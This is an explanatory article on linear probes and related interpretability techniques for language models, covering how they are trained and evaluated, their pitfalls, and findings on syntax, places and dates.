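# Linear probes and other simple techniques for reading what large language models represent, and why they work

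## What are linear probes and the other simple ways of reading a model?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal numbers to find out whether those numbers carry a particular piece of information, such as the grammatical role of a word, the truth of a statement, or whether a user wants help with something dangerous. Training the probe does not change the network. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

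Most probing work today concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone with a copy of such a model can inspect every number in it, but the numbers aren't labeled, so inspection alone doesn't show which ones relate to truth, French or chemistry. Probing is one of several ways to find out with little computation. Others include principal components, steering vectors and the logit lens. All of these methods treat the model's state at any moment as a point in a space of many dimensions and assume that some directions in that space have a meaning.

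### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. To predict the next token, it converts the final vector at the last token into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. A text of 100 tokens gives 4,800 activations in this model, or about 7.7 million numbers. A probe usually needs only one of those activations.

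Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector of each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write it as a sum. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the activation at layer ℓ is

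h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention output 1 + MLP output 1) + … + (attention output ℓ + MLP output ℓ)

where h_0 is the vector for the token before any layer has acted on it.

A probe at layer 30 can pick up something that layer 10 computed, because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Attention also carries information forward through the text, so the activation at the last token can reflect everything before it.

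Directions are safer to look for inside the vector than single entries with meanings, such as a 412th number that tracks whether the text is in French. A direction is a fixed vector w in the same space, and the dot product w·h (the sum of the products of matching entries) measures how far an activation h points that way. Elhage and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect single entries of the residual stream to have meanings. One could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour but entirely different entries. The direction would rotate with the space, so the dot product would stay the same.

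### Training a probe

Suppose the question is whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. The procedure is short.

1. Collect statements with known labels, for example 1,000 sentences about cities, half of them true and half false.
2. Run the model on each sentence and save the activation at one chosen layer and one chosen token, often the last.
3. Set some of the sentences aside, and fit a classifier to the saved activations of the rest.
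4. Measure how often the classifier is right on the sentences set aside.
5. Repeat at other layers, since the best layer is rarely obvious in advance.

The usual classifier is logistic regression. It converts an activation h into a probability p that the statement is true:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w holds one weight for each number in the activation, and b is a constant. When w·h + b is 0, the probability is 0.5; when it is 2, about 0.88; and when it is −2, about 0.12. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to make the average of −log(probability of the correct label) as small as possible. For more than two classes, the probe has one set of weights per class. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, note that this problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Fitting is also fast, especially once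 the activations are saved to disk. With the image network they studied, saving them raised the speed from about 100 examples a second to about 6,000.

Testing on new sentences is essential because the activations have so many dimensions. A linear classifier with 1,600 weights, one per dimension, can almost always separate 1,000 training sentences into two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect accuracy on the training sentences is therefore no evidence that the model represents the difference between the groups. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to limit this overfitting. They also need to keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split between training and test sentences. If "Paris is in France" is a training sentence and "The city of Paris is in France" is a test sentence, the test is too easy.

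*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares logistic regression with three other methods: a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap on either side; a small neural network; and a method based on averages. All but the neural network are linear. The linear methods each produce a direction and a threshold, and differ only in how they choose them.

### Difference-in-means, with numbers

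The method based on averages, which is simple enough to do by hand, subtracts one class's average activation from the other's and uses the difference as the direction. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), call it mass-mean probing and report that it identifies truth directions better than other linear techniques.

In a hypothetical model whose activations have only two numbers, two true statements might give (2, 1) and (4, 1), and two false ones (0, 1) and (−2, 3). The true ones average (3, 1) and the false ones average (−1, 2), so the direction is (3, 1) − (−1, 2) = (4, −1). An activation's score is 4 times its first number minus its second. The point halfway between the two averages is (1, 1.5), and its score, 4 × 1 − 1.5 = 2.5, is the threshold.

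| Statement | Activation | Score | Side of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1) | 7 | true |
| True | (4, 1) | 15 | true |
| False | (0, 1) | −1 | false |
| False | (−2, 3) | −11 | false |
| New | (3, 2) | 10 | true |

The new statement, with activation (3, 2), scores 4 × 3 − 2 = 10, well above the threshold, so the probe classifies it as true. The arithmetic is the same in a real model, but the vectors have thousands of entries and the averages cover hundreds of statements.

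Difference-in-means requires no fitting, so it is quick and fairly stable when there are few examples. But it ignores how the activations scatter around their averages. Suppose two entries rise and fall together for some reason unrelated to truth, such as the length of the sentence. Logistic regression can give them opposite weights to cancel the shared movement, which difference-in-means has no way to do. However, this extra freedom also lets logistic regression fit chance patterns in the training set.

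### Measuring how good a detector is

A probe produces scores, and a threshold turns them into decisions. Suppose a probe for harmful requests gives three harmful texts the scores 9, 6 and 3, and four harmless texts the scores 5, 2, 1 and 0. With the threshold at 4, it flags the texts that scored 9, 6 and 5, catching two of the three harmful texts and raising one false alarm among the four harmless ones. The share of harmless texts that a detector flags is its false positive rate, here 25%. Raising the threshold to 5.5 removes the false alarm and still catches two of the three harmful texts. Lowering it to 2.5 catches all three, but the false positive rate is again 25%.

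AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs. The texts that scored 9 and 6 rank above all four harmless ones, and the text that scored 3 ranks above three of them, so 11 of the 12 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

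AUROC is convenient for comparing probes, but it can hide problems that matter in use. If every score rises by 100 on a new kind of text, the AUROC stays the same because the ranking does, but a threshold set beforehand now flags everything. A probe with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms. Even a false positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms on a million harmless conversations. Because each token in a conversation gets its own score, the probe's users also have to choose how to combine those scores into one.

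### Principal components

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for and had labelled examples of, as BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, notes in its introduction to the subject. Principal component analysis needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting each activation by its position along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional map of the set. The technique is much older than today's language models. Barez and colleagues cite a 1991 study in which Jeffrey Elman used it to follow the internal states of a small network as the network processed a sentence word by word.

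The map sometimes shows clearly separate groups. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), true and false statements about cities began to separate around layer 8 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and formed almost linearly separable groups by layer 14. With more varied factual claims, the same procedure showed no groups at any layer.

Principal components give a good first look at a set of activations, but they can miss information that is present, because the directions of greatest variation need not be the ones that matter for a given question. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports an extreme case. At layer 12 of the model, the first component accounted for 92.2% of all variation but tracked almost nothing except the length of the vectors. After the researchers rescaled all vectors to the same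 length, its share fell to 26.1%. Maps of the principal components did not sort the statements into the four expected kinds, though linear probes could still separate coherent statements from incoherent ones.

### Steering vectors

The same geometry also works in the other direction. A probe takes the dot product of an activation with a vector. Steering adds a vector to the activation while the model is running, and the later layers then compute with the altered version:

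new h = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. In the two-number example, adding half of the direction (4, −1) to the false statement at (0, 1) moves it to (2, 0.5). This raises its score from −1 to 7.5, which is on the "true" side of the threshold. The change in score follows from the arithmetic, but we have to run the model to find out whether its behavior also changes. Steering can therefore supply evidence about what a model uses that a probe alone cannot.

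*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computed each steering vector from a single pair of prompts. The researchers ran both prompts through the model, subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed a new prompt. In one test, they steered the model towards weddings and counted related words in the continuations. Adding the vector at later layers had a stronger effect, but changing the last layer's activations reliably broke the syntax.

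A vector from a single pair of prompts is noisy, because the two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) criticised the earlier method as inconsistent across behaviours and sensitive to the choice of prompt, and instead averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. The average of many differences equals the difference between the two averages, so the result is again a difference-in-means direction.

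### The logit lens

A transformer already contains one set of directions with known meanings. To make its prediction, it multiplies the final activation by an output matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a direction, and the dot product with it gives the score, or logit, of that token. A researcher who writes under the name nostalgebraist proposed, in *interpreting GPT* (2020), applying the same matrix to the activations of earlier layers:

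logits at layer ℓ = W_U h_ℓ

The highest-scoring tokens in the logit lens show what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. For GPT-2, the lens works like a set of 50,257 probes, one for each token in its vocabulary, and needs no labels or training.

In nostalgebraist's examples, the readings were often nonsense in the earliest layers, then plausible but wrong words, and then the model's actual prediction, often well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top reading was "oreceptor" in a middle layer and "oregressive" in later ones. When GPT-2 correctly repeated the rare word "plasma" from earlier in a passage, however, the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

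It is a little surprising that the logit lens works, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, do the same computation, and give only gibberish through the lens. According to *interpreting GPT*, the layers tend to keep the same coordinates because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, and because common training methods favour many small changes over a few large ones. The match is imperfect, though, and Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call the logit lens "often brittle". Their tuned lens trains a correction for each layer, a matrix and a constant vector, to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final prediction. However, a correction trained to match the final prediction can skip over the steps that led there.

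Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed another refinement, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They measured how small changes to an activation at a given layer affect the final layer, at the current token and at later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. The lens uses the resulting matrix to translate middle-layer activations before applying the output matrix. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The method may not work on every model. A forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, found that on GPT-2 the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the plain logit lens did at all 11 layers, although its author fitted the lens on at most 150 texts.

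### Where the techniques came from

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than the transformer. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of earlier neural language models, the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" therefore gives a vector close to "queen". The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) suggest in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the 2013 finding helped make this idea prominent. They also show that the early evidence was uneven. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in earlier tests but fewer than 30% in a larger and more varied one.

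From about 2015, researchers in language processing trained classifiers on the internal states of networks to look for parts of speech, sentence length and similar properties. Alain and Bengio did the same for image networks in 2016, called their classifiers "probes", and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, they trained a probe for those categories at the input and after each of 16 blocks of layers. On images outside the training set, the probe at the input was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell after almost every block, reaching 94% after the first, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. The network's training objective applied only to its output, and nobody had trained the middle layers to make the categories linearly separable.

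This result is puzzling because a layer receives only the output of the layers before it, so it cannot add information about the photograph and may lose some. Alain and Bengio answer that a probe measures how accessible information is to a simple classifier, not how much information there is. They compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the raw code of an image file. The printout contains more information, but only the picture would help someone who needed to escape from the lion.

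Probes were also useful for finding faults. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 layers, far too deep to train normally, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then learned to classify handwritten digits, and its overall performance did not reveal a problem, but the probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal.

Another of their measurements makes every probe result harder to interpret. They placed probes in a small digit-recognition network while its weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% deeper in the network, even though the network had not yet been trained.

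## What does a successful probe prove?

In the untrained digit network, probes did well on a model that had learned nothing. A high score therefore can't establish by itself that a model has learned the property in question. When researchers report that they found a property in a language model, they may be making any of three claims:

- The property is decodable, meaning that some classifier can recover it from the activations.
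- The model represents the property as a variable of its own. When the property changes and the rest of the text stays the same, the activations move in a consistent way.
- The model uses the property. If someone alters what the activations hold about it, the output changes accordingly.

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't represent the property being probed, or represents it but doesn't use it. Suppose a model's activations identify the current word and nothing else. A probe could learn from examples that "cats" and "taxes" are plural and "cat" and "tax" are singular, and would score well even though the model had no variable for plurals. Or the model might compute such a variable in an early layer without any later layer using it.

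### Memorised labels and control tasks

A linear probe with more weights than training examples can fit even random labels. Each activation of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so fitting a probe to output the correct label, +1 or −1, for each of 500 examples means solving 500 equations with 4,096 unknown weights. If no activation is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for every possible labelling, so a probe should be judged only by its accuracy on held-out examples.

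Even held-out accuracy can mislead, because the same words turn up in the training and test sentences. A probe that memorised each word's usual part of speech would do well on sentences it had never seen. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this memorising a probe can do. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag, so that "cat" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

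| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

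On the real tags, the five results are within one percentage point of each other. But the large neural probe could also learn almost all of the random tags, so we can infer little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. Probes on the second layer are slightly less accurate than probes on the first and hardly more accurate than probes on an untrained layer, but they are much more selective than both. Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise tags.

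As Barez and colleagues explain, low selectivity means that we cannot tell what the probe relied on. It is not evidence that the property is absent.

A control task has to match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning work when transplanted. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. Position alone could not explain the real probes' success, because all 50 in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

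The method also assumes that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe, which may not hold. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned this assumption after testing a probe that replaces the separate classifier with a prompt to the language model itself. This probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, which would usually mean it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way.

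### How much information, and how easy to extract

There is also a more basic objection to preferring simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the number of bits that an activation R reveals about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. We can't compute the remaining uncertainty directly, but a probe's average value of −log₂(probability of the correct label) is never below it. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, H(T) − H(T | R), and the probe with the lowest average gives the tightest bound. To measure the information, we should use the best probe we can train, however complex it is.

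Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle one could reconstruct a sentence from its activations. Processing a sentence also cannot add information about it, so the activations must contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore recover the same amount of information from any model that kept sentences distinct, and we would learn about language from it but nothing about the model.

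Real probes are far from perfect, as Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show. They trained neural probes in eleven languages on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For English part-of-speech tags, uncertainty fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT's activations and to 0.39 with fastText's vectors. In Turkish, fastText reduced uncertainty by 0.13 bits more than BERT did. Perfect probes could not produce this result, because BERT's activations determine the word and the word determines its fastText vector. With the data they had, the probes failed to extract all the information in BERT's activations.

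Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, and that nobody had yet rigorously defined ease of extraction. Alain and Bengio make a similar point with their lion comparison. Hewitt (2024), in *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, describes probing as a way to estimate "usable information", which a network can construct even though it can't add information in the strict sense.

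Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn ease of extraction into a number. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

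L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | activations in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of classes, and p_i is the probability given by a probe trained on the first i blocks.

For example, a dataset might have 1,000 labels from two classes. The first 100 take 1 bit each. If a probe trained on them gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 in each of the other 900 cases, those labels take about 0.15 bits each, and the total is about 237 bits. If the probe has learned nothing and gives each label a probability of 0.5, the total is 1,000 bits. The code is therefore shorter for a property that a probe can learn from a few examples than for one it has to memorise case by case.

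Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a neural probe on ELMo's word vectors, before any layer had taken the context into account. The probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but encoding the random tags took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of the ten probe designs, but the real tags had the shorter code for all ten.

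### Untrained networks as a baseline

Voita and Titov also tested a version of ELMo in which they kept the word vectors but replaced all the later weights with random ones. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, probe accuracy was 97.8% for the trained model and only slightly lower, at 95.7%, for the random one. The code lengths differed more, at 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 for the random one.

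Neuroscientists met a similar problem in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain areas that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an equivalent result for language models, in which a probe on a copy of BERT with random weights could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

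The proposed remedy is to compare the trained model with many random copies of it. Train the same probe on B networks that have the same architecture but random weights, and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

A small p means random networks rarely match the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test can take fairly little compute.

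*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test, with 100 random networks each time, to three kinds of probe:

- **Sentiment in film reviews.** Probes on every layer of BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.
- **Latitude and longitude of places.** In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the word vectors alone let a probe explain about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers improved on the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network.

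The sentiment result doesn't mean that BERT lacks a representation of sentiment. The experiment used 1,000 sentences and averaged the activations over each one. Even when word vectors are random, "awful" has its own vector, and a probe can learn from examples that it goes with bad reviews. A test in which single words didn't reveal the sentiment would be more informative. The geography result better shows what a careful probing study can establish. Much of what the probe found was already in the word vectors, and the trained layers added a measurable amount.

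### Why random features allow a linear readout

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, October 2026) uses a classical result about random features to explain why probes work on random networks. Suppose each input x has some underlying quantities z(x), such as the position of an object in a picture, and a random network turns x into d numbers, f(x), each given by a function drawn at random from some rich family. The paper's proposition is that if the quantities depend smoothly enough on the input, a sufficiently large d makes it almost certain that some linear probe can recover them to any accuracy we choose.

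The proof works much like an opinion poll. A smooth quantity equals a weighted average over all the functions in the family. A random network contains only a sample of them, but the average over a large random sample is close to the average over the whole family. A weighted sum of random features is exactly what a linear probe computes. In the formal version, a good linear readout exists with probability at least 1 − δ when

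d ≥ k K² R² / (ε δ)

Here k is the number of quantities, K is the largest size a feature can have, ε is the squared error we accept, and R measures how complicated the quantities are relative to the family of functions. For two quantities with K = R = 1, a squared error of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, 4,000 random features are enough. If R is 10, the formula gives 400,000. So the proposition does not show that every property is decodable at the widths of real models. It also guarantees only that a good readout exists, and a probe still has to find that readout from limited data.

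Kutluozen and colleagues suggest running the prediction backwards as well. An ordinary probe predicts the quantities from the activations. The reverse test predicts the activations from the quantities:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − W z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

E is the average over inputs, and W and μ are the matrix and constant vector that best predict the activations from the quantities. The reverse score is the share of the variation in the activations that the quantities explain linearly. Suppose two of the 1,000 entries in an activation are the two quantities, and the other 998 vary just as much but are unrelated to them. An ordinary probe recovers the quantities perfectly, but the reverse score is 2/1,000, or 0.002.

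They tested this in a simulation. The quantities were the two coordinates of a random point in a square. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions scrambled the coordinates, and a small neural network received only the scrambled version. Some networks kept their random initial weights, while others learned to produce activations from which a linear readout could recover the coordinates. With 1,024 activations, the results were:

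| Network | Ordinary probe, R² | Reverse test, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained, without the penalty | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Random | 1.00 | about 0.2 |

An ordinary probe cannot distinguish these networks, even though the geometry of their activations is quite different. The network trained with the penalty maps the square of possible points to a flat sheet in activation space. The random network bends the sheet into a saddle, but the probe recovers the coordinates regardless of the curvature. The penalty matters because a readout needs large weights to pick up a quantity that barely changes the activations. Penalizing large weights therefore leads training to make the quantity account for more of the variation.

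All of the paper's tests on real models used vision models, so we don't yet know how language models would score. In DINOv3, an image model from Meta, an ordinary probe explained 88% of the variation in the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. When the same model had random weights, the probe explained at most 66%, so random features at this model's width of 768 could not fully account for the result. On the reverse test, the trained model scored 0.18 and the random one 0.02. But on two of three standard image benchmarks, the trained model had a lower reverse score than the random one, even though an ordinary probe worked better on it.

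We should expect low reverse scores in language models, and they would not count much against a probe. A residual stream carries all the information the model needs about a text, so a direction for truth might account for a tiny part of the variation and still be a real variable that the model uses. The problem is greater under superposition, where a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their test underrates such directions. A low score rules out the claim that the chosen quantities dominate the activations, but few people would claim that about truth or deception in a language model.

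### Predicting activations from many properties at once

Reverse prediction is more useful when it includes competing explanations. A probe may find grammatical categories in a model that represents only the words, since most words belong mainly to one category. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) address this in *Beyond Decodability* with an "encoding probe", a linear regression that predicts the model's activation for each word from several sets of features together, including the word's grammatical role and a fixed vector for its meaning. They then remove one set, refit the regression, and measure how much the unexplained share of the variation increases. The increase is what that set contributes beyond the others.

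In BERT, removing the grammatical features made the predictions worse even when the word vectors remained. The word vectors contributed more, but BERT's activations therefore also reflect grammar in a way that these vectors can't explain. An ordinary probe could not have provided this evidence that grammar is a separate variable.

Shen and colleagues also studied wav2vec2, a speech model, and found that the property that is easiest to decode need not be the one that contributes most to the activations. Ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at the best layer for that task, but speech sounds contributed more to the activations. The contrast was sharper in a version they had trained further to recognise speakers. Probes could still decode speech sounds from its top layers, but those layers represented the speaker's identity almost entirely,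 and removing the phonetic features from the regression made almost no difference.

The results of an encoding probe depend on which features the researcher includes. If grammar correlates with a feature the researcher left out, the probe overstates the importance of grammar. A large and detailed set of features can also seem more important than a small one. And because the method is only observational, it doesn't show whether the model uses any of these features.

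### Erasing and changing a direction

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to intervene. One way is to erase the property from the activations while the model is running and see what happens to the output. For a single direction w, the erased activation is

h′ = h − ((w·h − c) / (w·w)) w

where c is one fixed score that every activation will now have. In the two-number example from the previous section, the truth direction was (4, −1) and the threshold was 2.5. The activation (3, 2) scored 10. Erasing with c = 2.5 moves it to about (1.24, 2.44), which scores exactly 2.5. After this step every statement has the same score, and the direction no longer separates true from false. Setting c to 0 would be a poor choice here, because it would make every statement look false.

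Erasing one direction is often not enough, because other directions may still carry the same information. Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021, removes directions until a linear probe can no longer find the property, then checks how the model's predictions change. Removing anything from an activation may do some damage, so a fair test compares the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

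If the predictions change much more than in the comparison, the model probably used something in the erased directions. If they don't change, the result is hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Setting only A or only B to 0 has no effect, because the other still carries the answer. Someone who erased only one of them would conclude that the network doesn't use it. Real language models also have such backups. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that later parts of a model can compensate when researchers remove an earlier one, and named this the hydra effect.

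Changing a value can reveal an effect that erasing it misses. If the input is 0 and we set A to 1, the output becomes 1, so A does affect the output. In a language model, we can do this by giving a direction the value it would have had for a different text. If we move the activation for "the cat" along a supposed plural direction, the next word should change from "is" to "are", and the rest of the sentence should still be about a cat. Researchers have done this with models that play the board game Othello. They altered a model's internal record of the board and checked whether its moves fit the altered position.

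A specific prediction like this is much less likely to come true by accident than a prediction that performance will drop. Success still isn't conclusive, because an artificial change can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023. The evidence is strongest when erasing a direction removes a behaviour, changing it produces the predicted alternative, and doing the same to random directions has neither effect.

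### Why a simple probe's success is stronger evidence

A complex probe can compute properties that the model never computed. Suppose a model's activations have one direction for whether a text is in French and another for whether it is a question. A neural probe with a few hidden units could learn to detect texts for which exactly one of the two is true. The property would be decodable even though the probe, not the model, combined the two variables.

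If language and sentence type are represented only along two separate directions, a linear probe can't separate French statements and English questions from French questions and English statements. The probe adds up a separate contribution from each direction, so its scores for a French statement and an English question must have the same sum as its scores for a French question and an English statement. The first two scores therefore can't both be above the threshold while the other two are both below it. If a linear probe did succeed, something before the probe must have combined the two variables. That could be a wide random layer, as the random-features argument shows, so the comparison with an untrained network is still necessary.

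Hewitt and Liang may have seen a real case of a probe combining variables. Their neural probes often mistook "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for a plural name, while their linear probes did so much less often. They suspected that the neural probes had themselves combined a sign that the word was plural with a sign that it was a name.

A linear probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success. The property may be present in a form that the probe can't read, or the researcher may have chosen labels that don't match the model's own variables. Hewitt and Liang found that neural probes were better than simpler ones at identifying which word in a sentence another word depends on, even after limiting the neural probes' capacity to memorise. A more complex probe is the right choice for finding out whether information is there at all, for instance whether a model's activations would leak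 someone's identity.

A linear probe also resembles the first step of the model's own computation. Apart from some rescaling, each attention and MLP block in a transformer begins by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, which takes its dot product with many directions. If a linear probe can read a property at layer 10, layer 11 can also read it in one step. A neural probe with 1,000 hidden units may depend on a calculation that no later layer performs.

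## What have simple techniques shown that models represent?

Researchers have used linear probes and similar techniques to recover grammar, maps, dates, board positions, facts, refusals, character traits and emotions from language models. The evidence for grammar comes only from decoding, as does most of the evidence for maps and dates. In the other cases, researchers also changed the activations, and the model's output changed as they predicted.

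### Sentence structure

Word order doesn't directly show how the words in a sentence relate to each other. "The chef who went to the store was out of food" contains the string "the store was out of food", but it is the chef who has no food. Linguists draw these relationships as a tree that links each word to the words that depend on it. John Hewitt explains in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that "chef" is one link away from "was" in this sentence's tree, while "store", the word just before "was", is four links away.

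Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these trees in ELMo and BERT. Their probe is a single matrix, B. It multiplies the difference between two words' activations, and the squared length of the result should equal the number of links between the words:

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ links between word i and word j

Squared distances suit trees because they can equal the number of links between two words. If each link is a step of length 1 and all the steps are at right angles to each other, then by Pythagoras's theorem, two words four links apart have a squared distance of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

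Hewitt and Manning fitted B on sentences whose trees were known. For each new sentence, they joined the words into the tree with the shortest total length, as measured by the probe's distances, and counted how many of the correct links it contained.

| Source of the tree | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Joining each word to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| An untrained layer on those vectors | 59.8% |
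| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

BERT-large beat the untrained layer, the most important comparison, by almost 23 percentage points. The grammatical information also seemed compact, because although the activations had 1,024 dimensions, letting B use more than 64 or 128 did not improve the results further.

Not all of the structure is linear. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) found that a version of the probe with a non-linear distance did better in all six languages tested. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found larger weaknesses in linear probes of BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes tended to link words that were close together in the sentence. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a three-word gap between subject and verb reduced accuracy by about 40 percentage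 points. For the most deeply nested phrases, the probes did no better than distances between the raw activations. A word's predictability made little difference, though, which suggests that the probes don't simply detect common word combinations.

These experiments establish that much of a sentence's tree is decodable, but not that the models use it to choose their next words.

### Places and dates

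In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Meta's Llama-2 models. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places through each model, saved the activation at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for three sets of dates. The table gives the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, on names not used to fit the regressions. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

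| What the probe predicts | Linear probe, R² | Neural probe, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Location, world | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Location, United States | 0.86 | 0.87 |
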